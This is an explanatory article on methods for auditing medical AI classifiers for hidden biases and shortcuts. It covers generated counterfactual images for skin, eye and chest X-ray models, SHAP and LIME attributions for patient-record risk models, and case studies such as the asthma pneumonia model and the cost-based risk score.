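- Similarity: the generator should be able to undo its own change. Given the altered image and the original score band c₀, it should return roughly the original photograph, so G(G(x, c), c₀) ≈ x.
- Realism: a third network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated photographs from real ones, and the generator incurs a penalty when the discriminator succeeds.

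The training procedure minimises a weighted sum:

loss = target error + 3 × similarity error + realism penalty

Each goal rules out a useless solution. Without the target, the generator could return the photograph unchanged. Without similarity, it could replace every mole with the same typical melanoma. Without realism, it could change the score by adding noise that no person can see.

The team chose the weight of 3 by judgement, lowering it from the original technique's 100 until they could see differences between the versions. A different weight would produce larger or smaller changes, so the size of a visible change does not measure how strongly the classifier depends on the changed feature.

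A generator can also change features that the classifier ignores. In the original technique, the discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had received the same score. If melanoma photographs often contain a ruler, that comparison rewards the generator for adding one, even if the classifier ignores rulers. To demonstrate the problem, DeGrave and colleagues took a classifier trained on images without red dots and added a red dot to every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The original technique altered the dot along with the lesion, which would have misled an investigator. Their version, in which the discriminator compares generated images with real images of any score, left the dot unchanged.

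Even a good generator leaves traces, such as a slight blur or tint. Suppose it makes every image a little pinker, but the classifier does not respond to pinkness. The malignant version of a photograph would be pinker than the original, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the tint affected the classifier. The team therefore generated a benign and a malignant version of each photograph and compared the two with each other. Both have the tint, so it does not appear as a difference. This comparison does not remove flaws that the generator adds only to benign versions or only to malignant ones.

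The method requires access to the classifier's weights, because training the generator sends gradients back through the classifier. The team extracted the classifiers of two phone apps from their installation files. Training one generator took a week to a month on a single graphics processor. The COVID-19 audit also used generated X-rays, but its generator was trained without a classifier.

### What changed the answers of five skin cancer classifiers

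The audit covered five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm 2018 is an earlier version of a product that later gained European approval. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps. SIIM-ISIC is the team's smaller re-creation of the winning entry in a 2020 competition. The team trained two generators for each classifier, one on 20,260 dermatoscope images and one on 889 ordinary clinical photographs.

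They kept a photograph only if its two versions fell on opposite sides of the cut-off for all five classifiers and two dermatologists found no obvious flaws in any version. This left 100 dermatoscope images and 92 clinical photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The same two dermatologists then judged the pairs independently, without knowing which version the classifier had scored as malignant. The software shuffled the order of the pairs and the classifiers. For each pair, the dermatologists recorded which image looked more like melanoma and every difference they noticed. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs, and afterwards could also choose from a list built from those descriptions.

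| Difference between the versions | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network | Towards melanoma for DeepDerm and both apps, on dermatoscope images | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards melanoma, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
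| Pinker surrounding skin | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards melanoma for Scanoma | Not an established sign |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma, on clinical photographs | Not an established sign |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermatoscope images, sometimes towards melanoma on clinical photographs | Not an established sign |
| Prominent skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Not an established sign |

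The dermatologists noted a darker lesion in more than half of the pairs, and it was the most frequent difference for every classifier and both kinds of image. On clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was second overall. The dermatologists noted pinker surrounding skin most often for SIIM-ISIC on dermatoscope images, in 42% of pairs. These frequencies do not rank the features by influence, since a subtle change with a large effect could have a low count. A feature may be frequent because it occurs in many photographs, because the generator changes it easily or because dermatologists notice it easily.

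Some of the doubtful features may carry medical information. Skin grooves can indicate the patient's age, sun exposure or the part of the body. Brown spots, which also moved the scores, can indicate sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma. Colour balance is harder to defend, since it depends on the lamp and the camera. It was also the only feature the team could test separately, because software can shift the colour of a real photograph without changing anything else. When they did this to all 20,260 dermatoscope images, a pinker tint lowered DeepDerm's score, by as much as 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. This is the audit's best evidence, because the findings about the other features come from generated images alone.

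The finding about darker surrounding skin is the most worrying for patients and the least certain. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. If darker skin itself raises the score, patients with dark skin will receive more false alarms. But the darkening in the generated images could also represent dim lighting or a camera setting, and sometimes it was confined to a shadow or the edge of the lesion. DeGrave and colleagues point out that lighting could disadvantage the same patients indirectly, because many cameras reproduce light skin better than dark skin.

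The pairs also helped explain individual errors. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. ModelDerm missed a melanoma that it might have classified correctly if the lesion had been lighter and redder and the skin less hairy. A dermatologist would not normally take a lighter lesion as a sign of melanoma.

When the team retrained a generator from scratch, it changed the same main features, so those findings did not depend on one training run. A greater concern is that only 92 of the 889 clinical photographs passed the screening, and the results may not apply to those on which a generator failed. Objects that appear in few photographs, such as patches, were also unlikely to show up. The figures here come from the May 2023 preprint. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging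 generative AI* (2023), appeared that December.

### Separating the features with StylEx

A generated melanoma may be darker, redder and less hairy than its benign counterpart, so comparing the two does not show how much each change contributed to the classifier's prediction. StylEx, a method from Google, is designed to change one feature at a time. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied it to eight classifiers for photographs of the outer eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays.

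StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator that represents a picture as a long list of numbers, many of which control a single visual property. StylEx trains the generator to copy images so that the classifier gives each copy the same probability as the original, which means the numbers have to capture what the classifier uses. The software then raises and lowers one number at a time by a fixed multiple of its usual variation, regenerates the picture and records how far the classifier's probability moves. It ranks the numbers by the share of images in which the probability moves by more than 0.15, and discards any number for which the same change raises the probability in some images and lowers it in others. A panel of engineers, social scientists and a specialist doctor then watches the picture change as each top-ranked number varies, and discusses the likely reason.

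Several results were signs that doctors already know, which suggests that the method works. Spokes in the lens raised the predicted probability of cataract, and an enlarged left side of the heart raised the predicted probability of an abnormal chest X-ray. Other results looked like bias. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, which defines anaemia. It also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The panel concluded that the haemoglobin classifier had probably learned a confounder, which developers would need to deal with before anyone used such a model.

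StylEx also showed that fainter blood vessels in the conjunctiva, the membrane lining the eyelids and covering the white of the eye, raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. Fainter vessels there are a recognised sign of anaemia. A heat map that highlighted the eyelid could not have shown whether the model was using the vessels or the make-up.

Exposure affected the chest X-ray classifier's predictions, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The results section links a prediction of "abnormal" to darker, overexposed images, while the abstract links it to underexposed ones. The panel suspected that the classifier was using the portable-machine shortcut, because exposure varies more on portable machines.

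One association may reflect which patients were in the dataset. A classifier for poorly controlled diabetes gave lower probabilities when a pale ring around the cornea was thicker. The panel had expected the opposite, because the ring is more common in older people, whose blood sugar tends to be higher. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suspected that the older people who remained were unusually healthy. If so, the model would underestimate the risk for older patients outside the programme.

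These explanations are hypotheses. The team did not test the effect of eyeliner by photographing patients with and without it, as Winkler and colleagues had done with ink. In a later article with the same title, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) stress that the method does not establish causes. The team checked one explanation against the data. In a classifier that predicted race from X-rays, the position of the collarbones affected the prediction, and collarbones appear higher when patients are X-rayed in bed. The proportions of Black and White patients differed between bedside and standing images, in the direction expected from the classifier's behaviour.

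The results are also less certain for some tasks than for others. Lang and colleagues aimed for classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, but those for smoking and poorly controlled diabetes reached only 0.71 and 0.70. StylEx needs a lot of data and computing power, and it works best on standardised images. They expect it to have difficulty with ordinary skin photographs, in which the background, distance and lighting vary widely.

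Experts could see some of the changes that StylEx produced but could not describe them. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) raises the possibility that some models rely on patterns that people find hard even to recognise. Attempts to explain how networks recognise a patient's sex from the retina have accounted for only part of the networks' accuracy. An audit that ends with an expert's description will leave out any pattern the expert cannot recognise or describe.

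### Newer generators and known suspects

The generators in both studies learned by competing with a discriminator. Newer systems often use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps, or flow matching, a related technique that learns a continuous path between noise and image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) used flow matching to change a specified property of an X-ray, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the beam, while keeping the rest of the image the same.

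Their generator T takes noise u and a description a of the patient and the image. To alter an X-ray x, the software runs the path backwards to find the noise that corresponds to it, changes the description to a′ and runs the path forwards again:

u = T⁻¹(x, a)

x′ = T(u, a′)

The noise is supposed to hold everything about the patient that the description leaves out, such as the shape of the ribs. Training the generator doesn't require the classifier under investigation, so an investigator could use the altered X-rays to test even a closed model. But the investigator must choose in advance which suspected feature to test, as in the ink experiment.

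Xing and colleagues tested this by building a shortcut into the training data. They trained ten classifiers to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), strengthening the link between effusion and beam direction in each successive training set. Then they changed only the beam direction in test images. The classifier trained without the artificial link changed its answer for 11% of the images, and the one trained with the strongest link did so for 47%. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, so it would not have revealed the growing reliance on beam direction.

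Such a test needs a baseline like the 11% because the generator may alter more than the beam direction, which could change some answers. The researchers checked for this with separate classifiers trained to recognise each property. After a change of beam direction, the classifier for that property recognised the new direction in 99.6% of images, but the effusion classifier agreed with the original label in only 72.6%. The effusion classifier makes mistakes too, since it agreed in only 82.7% of images after a change of age, but changing the beam direction probably still added or removed signs of fluid in some images. The rise from 11% to 47% is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the 47% alone.

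The generators also differed in how often they made the requested change and how realistic their images were. When asked to add or remove fluid, an older type called a hierarchical variational autoencoder succeeded in 99.1% of images, according to the same check, but its images were by far the least realistic. A diffusion model succeeded in 33.8% and produced much more realistic images. The new generator succeeded in 65.9%, and its images were the most realistic.

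These failures matter most when a classifier's output doesn't change after an edit. Xing and colleagues added or removed support devices, a category that includes chest drains, in X-rays from another dataset, and the check confirmed the change in 72.9% of images. If a diagnosis stays the same after the generator was supposed to remove a drain, the model may not depend on drains, or the drain may still be visible.

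## How can bias be seen in models that work from patient records?

Many hospital models estimate a patient's risk from entries in the patient's record, such as age, blood pressure, earlier diagnoses and ward, without using images. A record is easier to alter than an X-ray. To test whether a model depends on the ward, an investigator can change that entry and run the model again. But the effect of one entry often depends on the others, and many entries are correlated, so changing one alone can produce an unrealistic record. For example, if the investigator changes the ward from intensive care to a general ward but leaves the ventilator settings in place, the record no longer matches any real patient.

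### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. It can also divide a model's prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital. With no information about the patient, it predicts the average risk, 0.10. It predicts 0.20 given only the patient's age, 0.40 given only the ward, and 0.60 given both. Together the two inputs raise the prediction by 0.50, but how much each one adds depends on which comes first. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across the possible orders.

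| Order | Age adds | Ward adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then ward | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Ward, then age | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Age therefore receives 0.15 and the ward 0.35, which add up to the rise of 0.50. For a model with M inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are available. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, as in the table.

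In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that, among methods that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only this rule has all three of these properties: the numbers add up exactly to the prediction, an absent input receives zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

### SHAP and LIME

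Computing exact Shapley values is rarely practical. A model with 46 inputs has about 70 trillion sets of inputs, and most models can't process a record with gaps in it. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method approximates the values. It defines v(S) as the model's average prediction over patients who share the known entries. In practice, the software usually fills the gaps with entries from other patients, as if the inputs were unrelated. One version, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of the possible sets and estimates all the Shapley values at once, using a weighted linear regression.

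LIME is slightly older. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model around one case. The software makes thousands of copies of the case with randomly chosen inputs switched off and runs the original model f on each copy z. It then fits a linear model g, limited to a small number of inputs, by minimising

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original case, so the fit is best near that patient. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

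The example with age and ward has only four possible copies. Suppose LIME gives a weight of 1 to the complete record, 0.5 to each record with one input missing, and 0.25 to the record with both missing. The best linear fit starts at 0.056 and adds 0.167 for age and 0.367 for the ward. It therefore predicts 0.59 for this patient, while the model predicted 0.60. The difference is small here, but LIME's attributions need not add up to the model's prediction, and they change with the choice of weights. They can also change between runs, because LIME samples the copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty that sampling causes.

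Both methods need only the model's scores, although SHAP also needs records from other patients to replace the values it leaves out. Both can reveal a shortcut that test accuracy alone would not show. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that classified internet posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. One of the influential words was "Posting", a part of the message header that occurred in 22% of the training posts, 99% of which were about atheism. They also mention a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. An attribution would list that number among the reasons for a prediction, and a reader could see that it did not belong there.

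### When race has a stand-in

Bias in patient records is often less obvious than an identification number, because several entries contain much the same information. One input can act as a stand-in for another when the two are correlated, as a patient's neighbourhood can for race in the United States.

An extreme case shows how this affects attributions. Half of a hospital's patients are Black, and all of them live in one neighbourhood where no other patients live. The inputs for race and neighbourhood are therefore both 1 for every Black patient and 0 for everyone else. The table shows three models that predict a patient's need for care. It gives SHAP values for a Black patient, computed in the usual way, which treats the inputs as unrelated.

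| Model | Attribution to race | Attribution to neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 − 0.10 × race | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.30 − 0.05 × race − 0.05 × neighbourhood | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 0.30 − 0.10 × neighbourhood | Not an input | −0.05 |

Although all three models predict 0.20 for every Black patient and 0.30 for everyone else, the attribution to race is −0.05 in one model and −0.025 in another, and race does not appear at all in the third. If ten inputs shared the effect equally, each would receive −0.005 and might be left off a chart that shows only the most important inputs.

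Dropping the assumption that inputs are unrelated does not solve the problem. If race were an input, SHAP's exact definition would give race and neighbourhood −0.025 each in all three models, even the one that ignores race, because knowing a patient's race reveals the neighbourhood and so changes the expected prediction. The usual calculation comes closer to showing which entries the model uses in its arithmetic, but it runs the model on combinations of entries that may never occur together.

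Correlations in real hospital data are weaker but very common. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, note that one method may emphasise a patient's breathing rate and another the oxygen flow, although both measurements reflect the same breathing problem. They also warn that SHAP and LIME show correlations between inputs and outcomes but do not establish causes.

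A low attribution to race is therefore poor evidence that a model treats racial groups alike, and leaving race out of the inputs does not guarantee equal treatment either. In the example, comparing the average prediction for Black patients with the average for everyone else shows the difference of 0.10, whichever formula the developer used. To make this comparison, the hospital must know each patient's race, even if the model does not receive it.

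### The asthma case

A model that people can read directly doesn't need a separate method to explain it after training. In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input a single weight.

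The researchers nevertheless decided against using the neural networks on patients, because another model in the project, which consisted of written rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that this was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that made their risk look low.

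The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried that they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment, and a network could then have associated pregnancy with low risk.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and trained an additive model:

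log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each fⱼ is a curve that shows how many points one input adds to or subtracts from the log odds. Training determines the shape of the curve, so risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb, which a single weight cannot express. The last sum covers a few pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, whose effects depend on each other. A doctor can look up each of a patient's values on the matching curve and add up the points. A temperature above 41.5°C, for example, adds a point or more, and one point raises a 10% risk of death to 23%.

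The model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The model again associated asthma with lower risk, but this time the researchers could see the effect on a graph and remove it by setting the curve to zero. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, possibly for the same reason. The original project had not noticed these two effects.

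The curves also revealed faults in the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset contained no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Someone had apparently entered all normal rates as 0, along with unmeasured ones.

### Readable models or explained black boxes?

The asthma case is a strong argument for readable models. The curve shows exactly what the model adds to the score, whereas SHAP and LIME approximate a model that remains unreadable. A readable model is also easier to repair, because deleting the asthma curve leaves the other curves unchanged. A neural network retrained without asthma can use stand-ins such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, both of which were in the dataset. Even in the readable model, deleting the curve may not remove the whole effect, since the curves for those inputs may already contain part of it. On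 these patients, the additive model sacrificed little or no accuracy for readability, although its own developers made the comparison.

Defenders of black-box models can argue that SHAP, too, would probably have shown asthma lowering the neural network's predictions. An explanation method that works on any model also lets a hospital examine a model it has bought and cannot replace.

An additive model can have too many terms for a person to take in. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as the best black-box model they tried (both had an AUC of 0.78), but it had more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the six that raised the risk most for each of three patients. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds of inputs contribute, even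 if every weight is visible. Caruana and colleagues also warn that adding or removing an input and retraining the model would change the curves of other inputs correlated with it.

A readable model can also be less fair than an unreadable one. In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 patients with a gender bias built into their outcomes, then trained a logistic regression and a random forest to predict who would return to hospital. Among patients who did return, the share each model correctly identified differed between men and women by 0.256 for the logistic regression and 0.055 for the random forest, and only the larger gap was statistically significant. This is weak evidence about which kind of model is fairer in general, because the bias was a fixed penalty, which is the kind of pattern logistic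 regression learns best, and the random forest was less accurate overall (70.1% against 75.2%).

The logistic regression's bias was at least visible in its weight for gender. The pneumonia results leave little reason to prefer a black box when a model uses only a few dozen measurements from a patient's record. The case for an interpretable model is weaker when the model uses thousands of inputs or free text, because people can't realistically read the whole model.

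### A score that predicted the wrong thing

A readable model would not have prevented the best-known case of bias in health records. Many US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used scores at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Unusually, they had the score's inputs, outputs and the label it was trained to predict.

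The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

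To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The bias came from the label, which used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, for reasons that may include poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination. The score predicted cost almost equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A developer who checked the score against cost would therefore have found no bias against Black patients.

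Input attributions would have had the same limitation. The Shapley formula uses the model's predictions but not the label, so it works the same way whether the model predicts cost or illness. A chart for this score would probably have listed earlier costs, diagnoses and medications, but it could not have listed race, which was not an input. A reader might have asked why past costs counted for so much in a score of medical need, but the chart would not have shown which patients the score disadvantaged. The bias in the asthma case was easier to see because it was attached to a single input and its direction contradicted what doctors know.

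Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health in each racial group. They confirmed the cause by training new models on the same kind of data with different labels, again without race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health with cost, while keeping the same inputs and training method, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

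Doctors made the final decision about many patients but corrected little of this bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%.

### Recent audits with SHAP

SHAP has been most convincing in recent audits when the problem was a single input that revealed the answer. In *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework*, Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026) trained models on the records of 1,121 children at an Indian hospital to distinguish four respiratory diagnoses, including "wheeze". SHAP gave unusually high importance to the doctors' free-text notes on the chest examination. The researchers read the notes, found phrases such as "wheeze present" that nearly stated the diagnosis, and removed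 the field. Removing it was partly a judgement call, because what a doctor hears through a stethoscope is also legitimate evidence.

A similar problem appeared in a dementia model. *Development and External Validation of a Machine Learning Model* (2026) reports that the most influential input by far was a score doctors use to rate the severity of dementia. The researchers removed this and other inputs derived from the diagnostic assessment, then retrained the model to measure how much it had depended on them.

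SHAP was less informative about race. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) compares two neural networks trained to predict which emergency department visits would end in admission, one with race as an input and one without. The data came from 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital. SHAP ranked the patient's main complaint far above everything else, followed by age, urgency and whether the patient had come by ambulance. Race made only a modest contribution, and adding it raised the AUC only from 0.838 to 0.839.

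The errors changed much more. The network without race as an input correctly predicted 53.5% of admissions of Black patients, while the one with race predicted 43.2%, missing about 730 more in the test data. For Hispanic patients, the share correctly predicted fell from 48.9% to 38.9%.

SHAP charts of overall importance hide how an input such as race shifts predictions for different groups, because they average the size of each input's attribution over all patients and ignore its direction. Adding race lowered the predicted probability of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients. These shifts are small compared with the influence of the main complaint, but they push most members of a group in the same direction, which is enough to move many borderline patients below the cut-off.

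To confirm that race was responsible for the shifts, the researchers trained both networks 50 times, starting each pair from the same weights wherever possible and presenting the data in the same order. They also repeated the comparison with equal numbers of patients from each group. The shifts remained but were smaller for Black and Hispanic patients. When the researchers randomly reassigned the race entries before running the model, the average shift for White, Black and Hispanic patients was 0.3 points or less.

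It is harder to say whether the network with race was wrong about these patients, because its label was the hospital's actual decision. The hospital had admitted 43.4% of White patients but only 28.6% of Black patients. If some Black patients should have been admitted but were not, the label is faulty in the same way as the cost label, and neither SHAP nor the error counts can reveal it. Removing race did not equalise the errors, as the network without race identified 64.7% of admissions among White patients and 53.5% among Black patients.

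Some researchers compute SHAP values separately for each group. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease* (2025) compared the average size of the attributions in White patients with that in other racial and ethnic groups and found no significant difference for most of the leading inputs. The paper treats this as support for the model's fairness, and it does suggest that the model used these inputs similarly across groups. But the cost-based score could have passed the same test, because a model can apply one rule to all patients and still be unfair if the rule predicts the wrong thing for some of them.

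Brankovic and colleagues recommend combining attributions with measures of how a model's errors differ between groups. Attributions would not show some causes of these errors, such as gaps in the records. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (2026), a review of US studies, describes asthma prediction models whose error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off children. Part of the reason was that 41% of the poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of the others.

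## Can these methods find a bias that nobody suspected?

The researchers who tested surgical ink already suspected that it affected melanoma classifiers. An investigator who takes over a finished model often has no specific suspicion to test. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model for grading knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues deliberately built models with this kind of fault and tested whether explanations would reveal it.

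### Planted shortcuts

The models had three tasks: to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray and to tell ten dog breeds apart. The researchers added one of three shortcuts to the training images of a single class, which for the hand X-rays was "pre-puberty". The shortcuts were a hospital tag with the letters MGH, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

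To confirm that a model relied on the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the shortcut's class. If more than 85% did, they treated the model as a shortcut model. In a clean model, fewer than 10% switched for any of the three shortcuts.

They then computed heat maps with four methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image) and guided backpropagation, which had done badly in the earlier randomisation tests. They compared the maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. A "perfect" map marks only the shortcut. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

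| Maps compared | Tag, three other methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three other methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on X-rays with the shortcut, against a perfect map | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Clean model on X-rays with the shortcut, against the same perfect map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | Not given | Not given |
| Shortcut model against clean model, both on X-rays without the shortcut | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |

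The first row represents an investigator who knows the shortcut and chooses X-rays that contain it. The maps marked the tag reasonably well but missed the blur. Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag. On knee X-rays, the maps were somewhat worse at marking the tag. The blur result is less certain because an appendix table with differently named measures gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for it, and the paper does not explain the difference. However, an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues also found that such methods fail on cues that are hard to see.

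The second row shows a false alarm. The clean model ignored the tag, but its heat maps still highlighted it and resembled the perfect map only slightly less than the shortcut model's did. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it.

The third row applies to an investigator who does not know the shortcut and happens to look only at X-rays without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would give no warning. The two models' maps were very similar with guided backpropagation. They differed a good deal with the other methods, but the shortcut may not be the reason, because the paper does not report how much the maps of two clean models differ. An investigator with only one model would also have no second model's maps for comparison.

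*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Its evidence also comes from comparing explanations of shortcut models with explanations of clean ones. Such a comparison can show that an explanation contains information about the shortcut, but a hospital that has bought one model will rarely have a clean version to compare it with.

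### Concepts, training images and people

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that do not use heat maps. One of them, concept testing, starts with a set of images showing a feature the investigator has chosen, such as the wrist or a hospital tag. The investigator trains a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's activations, to separate these images from others. The probe's weights define a direction in the activations, and the method measures whether the model's score for a class rises along that direction.

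When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the method detected the models' reliance on them with few false alarms. It had difficulty detecting reliance on the blur. When they tested only six anatomical regions that radiologists use to judge bone age, including the wrist and finger joints, the results for shortcut models and clean models were statistically indistinguishable, so these tests did not reveal the shortcuts.

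The other kind of explanation ranks the training images by how much each one influenced a given prediction. This ranking points to the tag only if the investigator starts with a tagged X-ray, in which case the top-ranked images are mostly tagged too. The ranking could even reassure the investigator, because more of the top-ranked images belonged to the correct class in shortcut models, which would normally be a good sign.

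The researchers recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend each of several dog-breed classifiers, rather than medical models, for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. Each figure in the table is the median rating of the shortcut models.

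| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, even without a warning. But the median fell below the middle of the scale only when participants had both the warning and a concept test. Training images also left the median for clean models at 3, so they may have made people doubt models in general.

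### Sorting the heat maps of a whole dataset

The "unknown" condition in these experiments makes a bias harder to find than it is in many real audits. If some of the training images contain a hospital tag, somebody who looked at every heat map would come across it. Nobody can look at 100,000 heat maps, but software can sort them into groups so that a person has to look at only a few from each.

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, does this. It computes a heat map for every image and then the distance between every pair of maps a and b:

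d(a, b) = 1 − (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The distance is 0 when two maps have the same pattern and 1 when they have no bright areas in common. Suppose each map has only four cells. Two X-rays on which the model used a tag in the top left corner both give (1, 0, 0, 0), so the distance between them is 0. An X-ray on which it used the lungs gives (0, 1, 1, 0), at a distance of 1 from both. Spectral clustering then links each map to its nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network where links are sparse. A small group far from the rest contains images that the model treated unusually, and a person looks at them to find out why. In ordinary photographs, SpRAy revealed that a model recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark.

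SpRAy's main weakness is that it works best for cues that always occupy the same place. In the example, a tag in the bottom right corner gives (0, 0, 0, 1), which is as far from the top-left tags as from the lungs. A later version avoids this problem by comparing the model's internal channels instead of pixels. For each image, it calculates how much each channel contributed to the prediction, wherever in the image the channel responded. If one channel responds to rulers, two images with rulers in different places will have similar patterns of channel contributions.

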